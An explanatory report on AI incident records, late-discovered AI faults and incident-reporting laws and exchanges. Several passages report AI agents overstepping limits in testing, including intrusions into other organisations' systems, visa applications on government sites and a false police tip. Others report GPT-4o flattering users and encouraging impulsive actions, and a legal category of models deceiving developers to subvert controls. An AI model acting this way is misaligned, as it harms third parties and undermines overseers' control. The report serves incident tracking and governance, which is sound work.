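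Language models can also assign codes. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo classified how people and organisations responded to 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. On a sample of 200 incidents that people had also coded, it was right about the actions 87% of the time and about who was involved 79% of the time.

This level of accuracy is adequate for common categories but poor for rare ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents have a certain cause, and a model is right 87% of the time both when the cause is present and when it is absent. It will find about 17 of the 20, but it will also wrongly flag about 127 of the other 980 (0.13 × 980). Someone would have to read all 144 flagged incidents to find the 17, which is still much less work than reading all 1,000. But reporting 144 as the number of incidents with that cause would be a serious error.

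Using several models can reduce such errors if they make different mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compares a security ranking with incident data, describes a vote by three language models on 6,639 incidents. The 342 from AIAAIC read like journalism, and the results for harm categories are less reliable than those for security categories. Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

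### What the records miss

The AIID and AIAAIC draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AIID, acknowledges that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational. A minor error that a user notices and corrects is unlikely to make the news. One nuclear reactor may record 6,000 minor events in a year, more than three times the number of incidents in the entire AIID. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

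Companies have some of the information that public databases lack. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A public database cannot produce such a figure because its editors rarely hear about the incidents that monitors detected.

Many public records do not involve a faulty system. Of the five incidents on the AIID's front page in September 2026, two concerned police officers who misused licence-plate readers to track people they knew. One concerned a man who allegedly made sexual deepfakes, and another concerned a knife attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan his crime. Only the fifth described a malfunction, in which an AI note-taking program for doctors falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The error was latent because it could do no harm until someone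 read or relied on the notes. The entry does not show how many other patients have similar errors in their records.

Entry dates can also be misleading. One of the two licence-plate cases is based on a television station's story from October 2022, but it appeared among the latest incidents in September 2026. An analyst who sorted incidents by date of entry would place it almost four years late.

The date of an incident may not show when the fault began. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the authorities had introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, or when the harm ended. The case could also count as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Public databases also lack version numbers for the systems involved, according to *Standardised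 schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*.

AIID researchers have proposed grouping incidents as "variants" if they involve the same system, the same cause and similar harm. This would help find latent failures, but it requires editors to know the cause. The AIID has separate entries for a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Many other reports of Tesla crashes lack the technical details that would show whether they involve either problem.

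The agent registry is better in this respect, because it includes flaws that researchers found by looking for them. Of its 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and only five of those involved actual harm. Like proof tests, these searches can reveal a fault before an attacker or an accident does. But the registry does not record how many searches found nothing, so readers cannot use it to calculate a failure rate per test. For 390 of the records, the sources also do not show whether any safeguard worked.

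### Rising counts and missing exposure

Mengesha and colleagues compared the AIID and the OECD monitor on the number of conversations with US users in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They also estimated exposure from OpenAI's published figures, surveys and web traffic.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 |
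| Matching OECD records | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Separate individual cases in the OECD records | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Most of the 77 OECD records were duplicates or general articles about the risk, but someone who looked only at the number of records would conclude that the problem had become almost ten times worse. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate records. This particularly affects latent failures, because investigating them may produce news for months or years.

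The AIID count is also hard to interpret because a single entry can describe many cases of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of cases in each entry. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot personas.

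According to the exposure estimates, the number of harmful responses rose while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. This conclusion is uncertain, partly because the researchers assumed that OpenAI's figures applied to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. When they simulated errors in the estimates, 59% of simulations showed a falling rate with growing use, about 10% showed a rising rate, and the remaining 32% showed a trend too weak to classify. The estimate also depends on a developer's data, because the public databases don't record how many people discussed self-harm with a chatbot or how often the chatbot responded badly.

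The agent registry has a similar problem. Among its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, actual harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. The difference almost disappears among records that became public in the same way.

| How the event became public | Assistants: harmful / all records | Fully autonomous agents: harmful / all records |
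|---|---|---|
| Real attack, or failure without an attacker | 6 / 7 (86%) | 30 / 33 (91%) |
| Vulnerability disclosure or research demonstration | 1 / 76 (1%) | 2 / 26 (8%) |
| Total | 7 / 83 (8%) | 32 / 59 (54%) |

Researchers had published many demonstrations of flaws in assistants, which added dozens of records without actual harm. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which type is more dangerous. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding them would raise the overall share of records with harm from 24% to 31%.

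The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids some of these difficulties by studying media coverage itself. It divides the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A growing share can show what the public is hearing about, but it could also result from falling interest in the other themes.

### What the maintainers say public records achieve

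McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the AIID gives developers a shared memory of failures. He started the project in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes. A developer planning a new product can look up similar systems and see what went wrong, even without a failure rate. News articles often describe the response to an incident too, and Popchanovska and colleagues extracted at least one action from 6,893 of their 9,705 articles.

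Kumar and colleagues compared the agent registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. Every test contains a malicious instruction from an attacker, but the registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands. A single documented failure without an attacker would have been enough to show that an agent could pass every test and still have the kind of fault that destroyed the Replit database.

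Public databases also have the advantage of being independent of developers. Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and its editors can publish it without the company's consent. So they can include cases a company would prefer not to publicise, such as suicides after long conversations with a chatbot. Many of the OECD's matching records on self-harm came from lawsuits.

McGregor thinks companies avoid keeping records of harm because plaintiffs could use them in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. An AI company that documents a harmful fault may be creating evidence against itself, whereas a mechanic who reports a problem to NASA has some protection from punishment.

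He acknowledges that companies and governments have not joined the AIID in sharing incident data, as he had hoped they would. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This might persuade more companies to investigate their failures, but competitors would learn about a shared fault only if the companies also agreed to exchange findings.

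## AI faults that were discovered late

News reports seldom show when an AI fault began or how many requests it affected, but the company that runs the service can often work out both from its records. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an unusually detailed analysis of this kind after users complained in August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

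### Three faults at once

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers for a longer window of one million tokens. From 5 August, its routing software sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

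The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally caused them to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third fault appeared when new code for choosing tokens triggered an older fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip.

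| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models affected | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Published share of requests | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | None | None |
| Fix or rollback | From 4 September | 2 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

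The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of the code that triggered the compiler fault. An earlier notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 9 September, dates the effects from 26 August to 5 September and lists the problem as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models. Anyone who had recorded the incident from the earlier notice would have had the wrong end date and an incomplete list of models.

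Anthropic does not give the date it identified the routing error. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September, so the dormant period was at most 30 days.

### Why tests and complaints did not isolate the faults

Anthropic checks changes with standard tests and tries them on a small group of servers or users first. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and a calculation with invented scores shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the expected score falls by

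0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. Two runs would need about half a million questions each before a difference of 0.16 points reached two standard errors. Even the 3.2-point drop expected in the worst hour would be less than two standard errors with 1,000 questions per run.

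The same fault is easy to find if the tester scores each type of server separately. With 100 questions per type, the expected gap is the full 20 points, more than three standard errors. The overall score hides the bad servers, just as a pooled failure rate can hide a bad oil platform. The actual gap may have been smaller, since Anthropic found that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

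Users were in a better position to notice, because many sent a lot of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each request had been routed independently, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 44 requests at the initial rate, or after about two at the rate in the worst hour. But the routing was "sticky", so a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before. Some users therefore got a long series of poor answers while others got none, and their complaints seemed to contradict each other.

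The share of affected requests also varied with how customers bought the service. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A company that used Claude through Google would have had almost no chance of noticing the fault. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an AI incident may be spread across cloud providers, developers and partner companies. A database that pooled complaints from these sources would need to record which platform each complaint involved.

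Privacy rules limited what Anthropic's engineers could see, especially in conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The engineers knew complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load balancing change, which seemed routine.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. This check should catch a repeat of the second fault, but it would not have caught the routing error.

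### A workaround that hid an older fault

Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero. Engineers added a workaround.

Anthropic later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and the token was dropped. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed code that corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

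The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to pick out the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they would hardly matter. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The symptoms also changed with the operations that ran before or after and with whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

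If the compiler bug was already present when Anthropic added the workaround, it stayed hidden for about eight months. Anthropic stopped using the approximate method after finding that the exact one was no longer much slower. Nuclear plants have had similar surprises after experienced mechanics left. In both cases, the people making the change had no complete record of what the old practice did.

### A fault that passed the release tests

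OpenAI discovered a very different fault within days. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

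This fault was in the model's behaviour, so users could encounter it on any server, unlike the Claude routing error. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first notice about the problem, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

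Before its release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared the new model with the old one by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That comparison relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If people tend to approve of flattery, the ratings would have encouraged sycophancy in training and then hidden it in the test.

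Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. Whether the fault was discovered before the release or on the Sunday after depends on how much evidence counts as discovery. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and allow concerns about behaviour to block them, even when the user comparisons look good.

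Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose what to include. Anthropic said it does not usually share this much technical detail, and it published the analysis after weeks of complaints. A company faces less pressure to publish when few users notice a fault. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, or calculate how many requests the second and third faults affected.

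### Studies of production incidents

Researchers can get a broader view by studying many incidents from a company's internal records, as *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) did at Microsoft.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

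Monitoring of the AI services thus missed more real incidents and produced more false alarms. Adjusting the alarm thresholds would probably improve one of these figures but worsen the other, so Microsoft would need better measurements to improve both. Incidents that people reported often went to the wrong team first, which the researchers gave as one reason for the longer delays.

Of the AI incidents, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments, and 14.5% were invalid inference, the category closest to Claude's corrupted answers. The study covers only detected incidents, so it cannot show how many faults both the monitors and the users missed.

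Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to the code, so most of the incidents caused by bugs must have ended without a code change. Restoring the service first is sensible, and engineers may have corrected the code later. If they did not, the faults may remain, as one did behind Anthropic's workaround.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a program that searches for documents and a language model that writes an answer from them. They took 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. Each incident had to have a documented root cause and to have either affected users or triggered a call to the engineer on duty. These criteria exclude latent faults that had not yet had any effect and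 failures that nobody could explain.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Document index no longer matches the search software |
| Generation | 31 | Model invents facts when given irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool delays the whole system |
| Orchestration | 28 | Agent repeats a failed step indefinitely |
| Integration | 24 | Components use incompatible data formats |

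Two researchers coded each incident, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. This measure corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the figure refers to the five categories, chance agreement would be about 20%, and the researchers gave the same code to about 87% of the incidents. But they reached this rate only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. The rate does not measure how often people at two different companies would independently choose the same code.

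In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while giving wrong or poor results. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new model but left the search software on the old one. The average similarity between queries and the returned documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

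The true average for silent failures could be much longer than 4.2 days. The company reports cover only 2024 and 2025, so they could not show the full dormant period of a fault that stayed hidden for five years, as the one in Horizon did. The open-source figures may also be rough, because a bug tracker shows when someone reported a problem but often not when it began.

At least one of the examples is doubtful. Paul and Nandy attribute the loss of 23% of a system's results to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python and a TypeScript program. Both languages normally store these as the same number, so the comparison they describe should not have failed.

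Paul and Nandy also ran a proof test of the monitoring, inserting known faults into a six-component test system to see whether various safeguards would catch them. Checks on the quality of what one component passes to the next caught 73% of the silent failures. One check raised an alarm if the average similarity of the retrieved documents fell below 0.62, which would have flagged the mismatched index at once. The right threshold depends on the system, and the researchers caution against applying their percentages elsewhere.

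### Gaps between occurrence, discovery and disclosure in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems. The dates in this table show how long such actions can go unnoticed even when a company has a record of them. All the cases listed involved Anthropic's models and occurred in testing.

| Case | Occurred | Discovered | Published |
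|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Intrusion at a fourth organisation | January | August | 9 September |
| Visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Late September | 9 October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the second from its follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Hoefer (2026) dates the visa applications in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that the White House said Anthropic had discovered the cases involving government systems in late September. Anthropic's October disclosure,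 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also covers the company's everyday use of Claude, which is closer to deployment than a test is.

OpenAI had a similar delay. One of its cases occurred on 18 June, and the company knew about it in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic notified the police about the false tip on 7 October. This was 81 days after the event, and Anthropic took 72 of those days to discover what had happened. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, and the US government told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. A deadline that runs from discovery, like the one for US nuclear plants, would have covered only the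 last nine days.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own test records two days later. It found the first three intrusions in those records the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

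The first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of records, including those of the January intrusion. Anthropic found these records in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The discovery moved the date of the earliest known case back by about three months, as had happened with the Horizon fault.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. Software first flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, found the four known intrusions again, and found no others as severe. Finding the known cases was a useful but small test of the search. A search that detects only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known cases may also have been easier to find than any remaining ones, because an earlier search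 had already found three of them.

Anthropic discovered the false tip less than three weeks after publishing this result. It considers the October cases much less severe than the intrusions, so they do not contradict its claim to have found nothing comparable. But outsiders cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic withheld the necessary details at the affected organisations' request.

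## Reporting rules and shared exchanges for AI incidents

A company that finds a fault in its AI system has usually been free to decide whether and when to tell anyone. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents, and two groups have proposed ways to share reports voluntarily. The legal deadlines run from discovery, as they do for US nuclear plants.

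### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which puts it to use. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or helps to keep a water supply safe. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

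- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses do not qualify, nor do latent failures found before they cause harm. By contrast, US medical device rules require manufacturers to report some malfunctions that have hurt nobody.

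The European Commission's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the amended text, sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting an incident after the provider becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

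Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, another law firm's summary, says that a deployer takes over these duties if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours. Under Article 73, providers of AI medical devices need to report only infringements of fundamental rights, so anyone looking for deaths linked to these devices will still have to search the medical device records.

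It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists it as in force from 2 August 2026, the general start date for the Act. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, makes no exception to that date for Article 73, but it postpones the sections that classify systems as high-risk. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until then, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for the reporting duty as well, which is the more convincing reading.

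Many older systems may never come under the rule. If a provider puts a recruitment program on the market in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the provider later significantly changes the program's design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The exemption therefore covers some of the systems whose faults have had the longest to lie dormant.

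The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

National authorities must pass every serious incident report on to the Commission. Some reports will go directly to the Commission, because the amendment makes its AI Office responsible for most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this a centralisation of enforcement. The change should also give the Commission a pool of incidents from across the EU, but Article 73 does not require it to publish them or to tell other providers what it has learned.

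### General-purpose models

The separate duty for general-purpose models, in Article 55, covers providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could have large-scale effects. It has applied since 2 August 2025, a date the amendment did not change, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that Article 55 requires a report to the AI Office "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it.

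| What happened | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

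Under the Code, the time limit for a first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after it learns of the event. The company must update that report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code also comes closest to requiring companies to look for incidents. Signatories must check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and help users and other outsiders to report.

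The first report must give the start and end dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and the relevant version of the model. These reports should therefore contain the kind of information that was missing from the General Motors part number. The required items do not include the date when the company introduced the fault. That date may appear in the root-cause analysis, which can wait for a later report, but an analyst could not count on finding it.

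Companies report near misses only as patterns they can reasonably connect to a serious incident, so a company with a hundred near misses and no serious incident has nothing to report. Signatories may also add similar incidents to the report on the first one, so the number of reports can understate the number of incidents, as with the FDA's summary reports.

### The United States and Australia

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computation used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

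The law counts four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

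The last of these is the only part of the definition that could capture a latent failure, because it doesn't require harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar definitions and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The federal government has made demands without passing a law. In October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) warned developers that they would not tolerate delayed notification. It is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. One of its leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other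 problems.

According to ExecutiveGov, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation, which also include notifying the government.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced NIST Internal Report 8621 on 2 November. The report describes a May workshop with more than 400 participants and sets out a plan for further guidance, but it creates no duty to report. MeriTalk describes a possible two-part update to NIST's incident response handbook, with one part on cyberattacks and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part could be useful for finding latent failures, since a secure system can still give wrong answers. Workshop participants said that investigators need prompts, outputs and records of the tools an agent used, but that this evidence may contain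 users' private information. NIST has set no deadlines for the new guidance.

Australia appears to have agreed only to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed an OpenAI agent's access to government data. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises coverage in The Guardian, describes the relevant recommendation as one to consider such a requirement. Companies will have no duty to report until a law or regulation creates one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has also promised a new AI safety regulator.

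### Two proposed exchanges

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents from the companies that build, host and use them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's ASRS as an example of the confidential reporting it proposes.

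Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. They include an AI system gaining access to someone else's system without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects it has no authority to do so. Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, which matters because several of the 2026 intrusions began as tests.

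A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure. The member would then send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. SAFE would look for control failures that recur across companies and publish recommendations, possibly with proof tests that other companies could run to check their own systems for the same faults.

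SAFE remains a proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were responsible for the best-known intrusions, were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the draft.

FLARE-AI lets anyone, including ordinary users, report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, point out that an attack on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in their forms. FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form of up to 30 fields, six of them required. It suggests recipients, such as developers, security agencies and the AI Incident Database, and produces a copy of the report that their software can read.

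The form has been online since July 2026, but only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the software produces a file and a list of places to send it. If more organisations agree, the same report will end up in several databases, and anyone who pools them will need a shared identifier to avoid counting it more than once.

### A fault that makes many answers slightly worse

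Suppose a software update to a popular chatbot raises the share of wrong answers from 2.0% to 2.1%. The chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, and the provider corrects the fault after 30 days. By then it has caused

100 million × 30 × 0.001 = 3 million extra wrong answers

Nobody has died, and nobody can identify a serious injury or loss that the fault caused. The next table shows the situation in early November 2026.

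| Rule or exchange | Status | Would it capture the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No; an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk |
| Article 55 and the Code | Duty in force; Code voluntary | No serious incident, so no report |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No |
| US federal demand | Reporting system planned | Unclear, but the emphasis is on security |
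| Australian reporting duty | Under consideration | No duty yet |
| SAFE | Draft | No; the fault involves no unauthorised access or exposed data |
| FLARE-AI | Demonstration with limited delivery | Yes, if someone notices and chooses to report |

The answer could change if the provider sold the same model for ranking job applicants after December 2027. If the extra mistakes fell mainly on applicants from one ethnic group, they might infringe EU rules against discrimination, and the provider would have 15 days to report. If the mistakes were spread evenly, each applicant would get a slightly less reliable assessment, and Article 73 would probably not apply. The provider would have to compare results between groups to know which case it faced.

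Reports of serious harm would be unlikely to reveal the fault either. If providers normally report 100 cases a month in which a wrong answer led to serious harm, a 5% increase in wrong answers would bring the expected number to 105. Under the Poisson assumption, chance alone gives the monthly count a standard deviation of 10, so an analyst at the AI Office would see nothing unusual. Reading the five additional reports would not help much, because they would look like the other 100.

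The provider is much better placed to find the fault. It could compare the two versions of the software on test questions, but as with Claude's routing error, the difference is so small that detecting it would take about 160,000 questions per version. None of the reporting rules would prompt the provider to run such a large test.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes a single system and a single event, and should also cover harm that builds up over many events. One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. Each program may have worked as designed, in which case no provider would have had a malfunction to report.

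There is still a good case for a high threshold, because regulators would learn little from a daily stream of reports about small changes in quality. A possible compromise is to count the number of affected users or answers as well as the severity of the worst result. Most such thresholds would require a report for three million extra wrong answers but not for an error that affected a few hundred people for an hour.

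### Confidentiality, immunity and control of the data

Companies are more likely to share an embarrassing failure if competitors, journalists and plaintiffs cannot read the report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. But removing names works less well for AI than for aviation, where so many pilots report to NASA that any one of them is hard to identify. Only a handful of companies run chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, so a description of the fault may be enough to identify the company.

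Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that reports should be confidential and their lessons public. He points out that ASRS works this way, whereas a closed exchange would leave outside developers repeating mistakes that its members already understand. The company involved could correct errors and warn of specific dangers, but would not have the final say on publication. Some delay is reasonable if the details would help an attacker. Delay is harder to justify for a routing error or a faulty compiler, which nobody outside the company could exploit.

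Legal immunity is harder to settle. SAFE offers no legal protection to members that report, and Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". Nvidia helped write the draft, so his impression may not be typical. The European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. But that would not stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

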